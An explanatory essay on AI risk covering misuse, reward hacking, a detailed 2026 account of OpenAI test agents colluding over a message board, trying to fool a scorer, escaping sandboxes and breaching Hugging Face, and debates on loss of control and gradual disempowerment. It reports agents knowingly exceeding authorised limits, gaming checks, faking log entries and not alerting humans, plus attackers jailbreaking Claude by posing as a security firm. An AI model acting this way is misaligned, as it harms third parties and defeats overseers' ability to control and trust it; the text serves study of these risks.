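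In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos' summary of a *New York Times* analysis. That would fit Sandberg and Nelson's view that powerful actors are the likelier source of an attack. Experts disagree about how much difference AI has made so far. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy told the newspaper that current chatbots had a fairly small effect; he was more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement in which experts who met in London in April warned that AI is already lowering the expertise needed for misuse.

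### AI-run espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers exploited the dual-use problem by telling Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences.

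Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, AI helped the attackers more by saving labour than by giving them new abilities. A state that already has skilled hackers could then attack many more targets with the same staff.

### How training can reward the wrong behaviour

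AI systems can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. Training rewards what developers can measure, which is seldom exactly what they want, so a system may earn the reward without doing what they intended. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The boat circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the course.

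Suppose an AI system in training attempts a faulty task 10,000 times, and the task has no honest solution. In 100 attempts, it happens to fool the program that marks its answers. Only those attempts earn a reward, so training strengthens only the habit of fooling the marker. A shortcut that works just 1 per cent of the time can therefore come to dominate, although no engineer wanted it.

An OpenAI technical report published in August 2026 gives real examples. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. The website offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that both cheating and this kind of trespassing had become more common as training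 went on. It added that acceptable and unacceptable behavior are hard to tell apart, because users often want an agent to find a clever shortcut.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's report explains how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a second account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

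OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to retrieve a secret from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. Of these tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and in many of them the specified flaw probably gives no way to reach the secret. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that protect its public products and ran the agents in *sandboxes*, closed environments without direct access to the internet. It launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were not involved in the events that followed.

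On 8 July 2026, agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared service that OpenAI had provided for fetching software. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret for any task. But in the reasoning they wrote out before acting, the agents assumed that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform. They could have passed by submitting the secrets.

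The search led them to Hugging Face, where many expected to find information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that the site's users had exposed online, and the next day agents entered the company's internal systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

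Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own infrastructure. The staff found that the agents' stored files included credentials Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

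METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This contradicts early accounts that made the agents sound oblivious, such as Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

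OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classed about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating.

METR's evidence has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says that it marked every removal important to its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of future incidents to do so. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training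 that had rewarded similar cheating and, in rare cases, improvised communication between agents.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

### Malfunction or carelessness

The July attack was a malfunction, because OpenAI did not intend it. If the agents' written reasoning is reliable, it was also misalignment as Shah and colleagues use the term, because the agents recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

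It was also careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's report allows a fairly exact reconstruction:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared software service and set off an alert | Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that it could continue |
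| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the service offline and made repairs |
| 7–13 July | Built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July and did not detect the attack |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the importance of the message board, and the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. It concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response. In legal terms, missing the notes in May looks like negligence. By 5 July the company knew that agents in this test had taken control of one of its systems. Restarting the test two days later was closer to recklessness, although staff had fixed the known flaws.

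The impossible tasks were another avoidable cause. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Excluding them would have removed most of the pressure to cheat.

OpenAI also found that its agents can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. Customers are therefore probably much safer than the incident alone suggests. But measuring a model's full abilities requires switching off some of these protections, so tests need stronger containment than products do. In July the containment was too weak, and Hugging Face was exposed to a risk it had never agreed to.

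Attackers could deliberately use AI agents to do what these agents did without being asked. OpenAI expects hostile groups to build similar teams of agents and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat to large organizations.

### From incidents to catastrophe

The attack killed nobody. One of the investigators still called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. To get from incidents like this to a sudden and catastrophic loss of control, one has to accept roughly five premises:

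1. Training sometimes produces systems that knowingly break their developers' rules.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that give them reason to resist human control.
3. They will become capable enough to succeed.
4. Developers will run such a system before they have found and fixed the problem.
5. The system will then cause a catastrophe before people can regain control.

The July incident supports the claim about rule-breaking most directly. Agents repeatedly stated a limit and then crossed it, and the danger of this does not depend on what, if anything, a model experiences. Sceptics can object that "knowingly" claims too much, because a model's written reasoning may not be the true cause of what it does. They can also cite OpenAI's description of the case as a rare combination of impossible tasks, long running times and messages from other agents, but the breaches at Anthropic make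 it harder to treat July as a freak event.

The argument for expecting AI systems to resist control is called *instrumental convergence*. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and avoids interference, and Bostrom later developed the argument. Critics object that this describes a machine with one fixed long-term goal, whereas trained models seem to have a loose collection of habits. The evidence from July is mixed. Agents did collect credentials and computing access because these might be useful later. But they rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automatic checks, and some sacrificed their own chance of passing to gain information for the others. An agent focused on its own survival would not be expected to give up its run so readily. A group of agents could still resist control even if no member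 tried to preserve itself.

Within days, the agents got out of their sandboxes and into another company's working systems. By 19 July they had also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Sceptics of the agents' capability can point out that they badly misjudged their situation, never found a general way to fool the scorer, and depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Both sides agree that models are improving, but they disagree about whether defenders, who have the same models, will improve as quickly.

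*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that organizations let a system do important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so developers should find dangerous faults in time. This is Wildavsky's trial and error applied to AI, and it works only while the errors are small enough to survive. Events since July partly support the argument, because OpenAI shut the model down and is adding monitors that it says would have caught most of the dangerous actions. But the agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still being tested, before any customer had trusted them with any work.

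Monitoring also has weaknesses. METR found small faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, though OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Agents may also be poor at monitoring one another. None of the 1,200 agents alerted a human. If each had had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that none would was 0.99^1200, or about one in 170,000. So either the chance was much lower than 1 per cent, or the agents tended to make the same choice, as might be expected of copies of two models reading the same messages.

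The step to catastrophe has the least evidence. Access to another company's servers falls far short of Bostrom's threshold of civilizational devastation. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. Those who expect catastrophe reply that a system could pay or deceive people into doing physical work, and that economies increasingly depend on networks it could disrupt. They add that nobody can predict exactly how a much more capable opponent would win, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves. Sceptics object that a danger with no specified mechanism is almost impossible to test. A gradual loss of human influence does not depend on this step, because it would not require a takeover.

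In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the six premises of a similar argument probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming the earlier premises were true. Multiplied together, they imply about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers' estimates ranged from far below 0.1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

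Moderate disagreement about each of the five premises above can produce a range this wide, because the probabilities are multiplied together. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 33 per cent overall. At 50 per cent each the result is 3 per cent, and at 20 per cent each it is 0.03 per cent, about a thousand times lower than the first figure. Some critics distrust the method because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and multiplying many such cautious estimates produces a low overall probability.

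The same arithmetic limits how much one incident should change an estimate of the overall risk. A person who gave the premise about rule-breaking a 50% chance before July, and now considers it certain, should double their estimate. The incident would justify a larger change only if it also altered their view of the later premises, and it provides very little evidence about the last one.

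## Gradual disempowerment through the adoption of AI

A sudden loss of control would require AI systems that defeat people's attempts to stop them. Some researchers also fear a slower outcome in which no system rebels. People and organizations would hand one task after another to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, until human beings had little influence over the economy, culture or the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps. They make six claims:

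1. Large social systems, such as governments and economies, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to work.
3. If the systems came to need people less, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want.
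4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift in this way, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the fact that governments and economies need human labour and thought. People have visible influence through elections and boycotts, but they also have influence because a government that mistreats its citizens has to worry that they will stop working, paying taxes or obeying orders. People rarely notice this second kind of influence, because no government or economy has ever managed without human labour and thought.

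Each adopter would consider only its own task, and nobody would decide how much AI society should adopt overall. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a form of adoption without deliberation, even if every adopter thinks carefully.

### The economy

Workers' pay makes up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that in the economy, people mostly produce things for other people. A woman can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because someone wants her work. If AI did her job and most other jobs for less, she would have less money to spend, and businesses would have less reason to supply what she wants.

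Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of income as remarkably stable for over a century. Some official measures show it falling since about 2000, long before today's AI, but wages are still most households' main source of income.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to others. A calculator does a sum, but someone has to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, so displaced workers might have no better job to move to. A company can also copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, whereas an accountant takes years to train. Expectations could speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will study it, and firms that can't find accountants will have another reason to use AI.

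Workers would also lose some of their deliberate influence, because a strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer can't do without the strikers.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas, habits and beliefs that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed living people to carry them, which has limited the harm they could do. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that practised celibacy, had thousands of members in the 1840s and have only a handful today.

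AI can write, recommend and pass on ideas without being harmed by them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of instructions, users could then get other companies' models to imitate Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The persona also spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could develop without people.

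The speed of AI is a separate worry. A company could use AI to test thousands of versions of a message and keep whichever held people's attention longest. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they might have much less time to learn to resist messages refined this way.

### The state

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to provide schools and political rights.

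Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Such governments can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of powerful groups. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it earns a lot from oil and gas and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

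People who enforce a government's orders can refuse them. In August 1991, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government that used AI-controlled weapons and surveillance instead of people might not face such refusals, and these systems could help it stop protests before they grew.

### How each weakens the others

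These systems can correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but one can also influence another in ways that harm the public. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape government policy and people's attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from AI could likewise fund campaigns against limits on its use, win more business as a result, and spend some of the profit on further campaigns.

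Remedies for one form of disempowerment can create another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. If it also regulated AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they read about the government.

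Connections between systems can also limit harm, because well-informed voters could use the state to protect wages and the press. Kulveit and colleagues show that the harmful cycle is possible, but they don't measure whether it is stronger than the protective one.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of what happens, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An invented economy shows the difference:

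| | Total output | Labour's share | Workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

In the middle row, workers earn two-thirds more than today, but they receive only a tenth of the economy's income and lack most of the influence over what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the states around them.

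Higher pay would not always prevent absolute disempowerment. AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy. If that doubled the cost of everything workers bought, pay of 100 would buy only what 50 buys today.

Relative disempowerment could meet the definition of an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, if people permanently lost the ability to direct most of the world's resources.

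### One ministry's decisions

Suppose a ministry employs 1,000 officials to decide 500,000 benefit claims a year. It buys an AI system that drafts each decision for an official to sign. Two years later, auditors review 10,000 drafts that officials changed. The changes corrected 4,000 mistakes and introduced 6,000 new ones, so the ministry would have made 2,000 fewer mistakes by leaving those drafts alone. The ministry then has officials check only one claim in ten, which requires about 100 of them.

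| Year | What the ministry does | Why it looks sensible | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has AI draft every decision | Claimants wait a day instead of six weeks | Very little |
| 3 | Checks one claim in ten | Officials' changes were making the results worse | Most claimants' chance that an official will notice unusual hardship |
| 5 | Stops replacing officials who leave | 100 can do the remaining checks | Officials' power to halt the system by refusing to work |
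| 8 | Asks the AI to draft new benefit rules | It can predict the effect on every household | Much of the debate over which options to consider |
| 12 | Ends routine checks | Few remaining staff can decide a claim unaided | The ability to return quickly to the old system |

Nobody in the example wants to weaken citizens, but a minister who refused any one of these steps would have to defend slower payments, higher costs or more mistakes. A company in the same position might lose customers to a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure on firms to grow as AI gets better at making decisions about investment and supplies. They expect governments to also face such pressure from rival states.

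The example assumes that the AI is more accurate and that voters never object. Real governments have withdrawn automated systems after people objected. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia used a crude automated calculation, not modern AI, to wrongly demand money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients. The government abandoned the method in 2019 after legal challenges and later agreed to repay the money. But Robodebt's mistakes were obvious and its victims were angry, and courts and journalists would have much less to object to in a system that made fewer mistakes than people.

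### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that wages could disappear but denies that people would therefore lose control of the economy, because they also get income from the shares, land and buildings they own. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, the income from their work goes to their owners. If they did earn wages, competition between endless copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give it to people.

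Davidson extends the argument to culture and the state. People who own most of the wealth could pay for books, films and AI companions that are good for them. The main governments and AI companies may have only a few dozen leaders between them. These leaders would want to keep their power, and their AI advisers, if truthful, would warn them before they lost it.

He therefore thinks gradual disempowerment is convincing only if the AI is misaligned and so fails to serve the people who rely on it, or if a small group of people ends up with power rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

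Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Developers could have millions of AI systems work on the problem, and moderately trustworthy systems might make their successors more trustworthy. If the systems secretly sabotaged this research, that would be the more familiar danger of AI seeking power.

### The replies

Kulveit and two of his co-authors, David Duvenaud and David Krueger, replied to Davidson in the comments on his post. Kulveit mainly argued that the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well, he thinks people could still gradually lose power. If it means that an AI does what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agrees that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment.

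On ownership, Kulveit answered that people may struggle to own a fair share of an economy whose most valuable companies keep changing. Property rights also protect people only while a state enforces them. One of his co-authors added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. The co-author also pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

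Davidson and another participant replied that limits on investment would apply to AI systems at least as strongly as to people. Such limits would make the owners of AI richer than everyone else, but would not make AI richer than humanity. Davidson has the better argument on this point, because *Gradual Disempowerment* explains well why workers would lose income but gives much less reason to think that AI systems would receive it.

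Kulveit's replies on culture and the state are harder to answer. He argued that culture shapes what consumers want, so wealth does not guarantee control over it. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can influence Elon Musk, one of the world's richest men. He added that government AI would probably serve the institution rather than its nominal leader. Leaders might then end up merely approving the AI's decisions, while an AI that served a president personally could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

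Kulveit illustrated the gap between formal and real power with the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The commenter thought this history resembled a violent AI takeover more than a gradual loss of power.

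The other co-author suggested why leaders might knowingly give up control. A politician or chief executive could accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Rivals who refused such bargains might fall behind within that century. Safer AI might also be less capable, in which case competition would discourage people from using it even if they knew how to build it. Davidson would call that misalignment, so here the two sides disagree more about terminology than about how dangerous the problem is.

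Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In his version, about 20 companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Because customers prefer AI that flatters them, few companies sell AI that tells them unwelcome truths. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the idea that AI deserves to inherit the Earth. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such large changes unlikely.

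Most people would be in much the same position whether all of humanity lost power or a small elite kept it. In both cases they would lack the bargaining power that comes with earning wages and have little influence over the state. But the remedies would differ, because a human elite can be overthrown, persuaded or taxed, and its members may still care about their relatives and their reputations.

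### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence causes further losses, but neglect the opposition these losses would provoke. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to win limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organize.

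Jedlička expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it, and others to organize against it because they have lost theirs. What people believe about AI could matter as much as what it does. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. Likewise, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval before anyone has built it. He calls this a *social singularity*.

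Jedlička also expects the effects of AI to differ between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate.

Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not guarantee that people will keep their influence. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted police to suppress much of the unrest. Countries that held back from adopting AI might also become weaker than their rivals, which could narrow the differences in how far countries adopt it. Jedlička makes a good case that gradual scenarios leave out important causes, but he doesn't show that those causes would lead to a better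 outcome, and a violent conflict over AI could itself be a catastrophe.

### How quickly people hand over work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society will absorb AI over decades. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into useful products, and people and organizations must change how they work. Factories took roughly 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild their plants around the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. If they are right, institutions will continue to need people, contrary to the central assumption of gradual disempowerment.

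They illustrate slow adoption with an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has since grown a lot. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population.

Businesses have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in nearly five more years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any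 effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent.

AI has not replaced most workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement. But they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If firms stopped training people for work they planned to automate, these young workers would probably suffer first, though the gap could have other causes.

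AI laboratories have handed over far more of their own work:

| Laboratory | What it reported in 2026 | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May | Lines of code don't measure who chose what to build |
| Anthropic | Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work |
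| OpenAI | Its AI could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks needed human help |

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right so far about the wider economy, but their account fits AI laboratories less well. Anthropic went from using AI for almost none of its research to using it for a quarter in six months. Laboratories are unusual because their staff understand the technology and can check much of its output by running it, whereas hospitals and courts cannot test a decision so easily. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on rapid change, so slow adoption would only delay gradual disempowerment unless people used the time to protect their influence.

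### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Individuals can also let AI do too much of their thinking. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

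They looked for three ways in which a conversation might mislead someone:

- *Reality distortion*, when a user could come to hold false beliefs. In some conversations Claude confirmed that government agents were stalking the user.
- *Value judgement distortion*, when a user hands over moral judgements. Some users asked Claude to decide whether a partner was abusive, and accepted its verdict.
- *Action distortion*, when a user hands over important personal decisions or actions. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them.

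To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues used AI models to grade the conversations. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a person's, which is fairly loose agreement on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

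These ratings measure the potential for harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. In the second group, some users regretted sending a message that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

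Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. But the increase was gradual, and they could not identify its cause. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. People who choose to rate a conversation are also not typical users.

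Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs up than average for all three kinds of distortion. Training an AI to earn high ratings might therefore encourage these distortions. However, in a separate test with 360 invented prompts, one of Anthropic's models for scoring answers during training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers. Users' ratings were lower than average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, but higher than average when they had adopted a false belief, probably because they had not noticed the mistake.

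None of this tests whether humanity is losing influence over its institutions. Whether a person uses AI wisely is a separate question from whether her employer and government still depend on her work. She could use Claude wisely every day and still lose her job to it, along with her power to strike. Sharma and colleagues describe societal disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. They suggest the two might be connected if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even when the teams' work no longer reflects what their human members value.

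Testing the societal claim would require following institutions over many years. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, AI's role in law and policing, and whether elections still change what governments do. A change in only one of these measures would not be enough to confirm the claim. For example, workers could lose income to shareholders while people as a whole kept control.

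### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

Davidson argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If an AI understood what people wanted and pursued it better than they could, refusing its help might cause needless poverty, disease or war. People already give up control to surgeons and pilots without feeling oppressed.

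But a patient can choose another surgeon and a country can ground an airline, whereas people who had permanently handed power to an AI could not correct the mistake if they were wrong about its alignment. People also disagree about what a good future would be, and their wishes change. A system that faithfully served the majority in 1850 would have protected many practices that people now condemn. Davidson's argument is strongest when the AI is demonstrably trustworthy and people can still reverse the decision to hand over power.

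Another difficulty is that people might agree to give up power only because AI-generated media convinced them to. The commenter who objected to Kulveit's example of the monarchy was more optimistic, noting that French aristocrats read Voltaire and some came to support reforms that reduced their own power, partly because his arguments were good. AI writers competing freely might likewise persuade people to give up control only if doing so was right. This would require good arguments to spread better than flattering ones, but users rated the flagged Claude conversations higher, which gives some reason to doubt that they will.

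### What permanence would require

People have often had little influence and later gained more. After the Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's population, workers became scarce and many peasants in western Europe won higher wages or greater freedom. Gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity could not later regain its influence.

If people have a 10 per cent chance in each generation of regaining their influence, the chance that they are still powerless after 20 generations is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If the chance of recovery is only 1 per cent per generation, they have an 82 per cent chance of still being powerless after 20 generations, but they would probably recover eventually. The loss would be permanent only if the chance of recovery fell towards zero and stayed there.

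At least four things would probably have to be true for that to happen:

- AI and robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. Until then, the workers who maintain them could bring the system to a halt.
- People could no longer take back the work, because they had lost the skills or because armed machines prevented them.
- No powerful country remained under human control, or any that did was too weak to help the others.
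- Whoever held power, whether AI systems or a small human elite, never chose to share it.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how people might lose the necessary skills. Institutions that keep diverting money and experts to visible emergencies lose the staff who plan for distant dangers. These institutions then rely more on AI, which gives them less reason to train replacements. Eventually, rebuilding the lost expertise costs more than any institution is willing to pay, though officials may still have the legal right to overrule the AI.

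Sahoo's simulation reaches this point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with measures such as formal ways to challenge AI decisions. Those dates depend on assumptions about how quickly skills decay, so they are not evidence of when it would happen. The mechanism is plausible, and the invented benefits ministry would suffer from it by its twelfth year. But its staff could relearn how to decide claims if people had the money, time and power to insist on it. Losing the skill would make recovery slow and expensive, and would make it impossible only in combination with the other conditions.

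Current AI meets none of the four conditions. People still build and repair the machines it runs on, and Anthropic could put people back in charge of the quarter of its research that Claude leads, though it would probably fall behind its competitors.

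## Whether adoption should wait for deliberation

The case for studying a technology before wide use is clear when it could do permanent harm. A country may have no way to remove a gene drive from the wild after releasing it, whereas a company can usually abandon an AI system and go back to its old methods, at some expense. But people also die while they wait for useful inventions, and some dangers become visible only in use.

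### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted a weak form of the *precautionary principle* in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The agreement still lets them weigh costs and decide how much evidence of danger they need.

In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Read strictly, this means nobody may use a technology until they have proved it safe.

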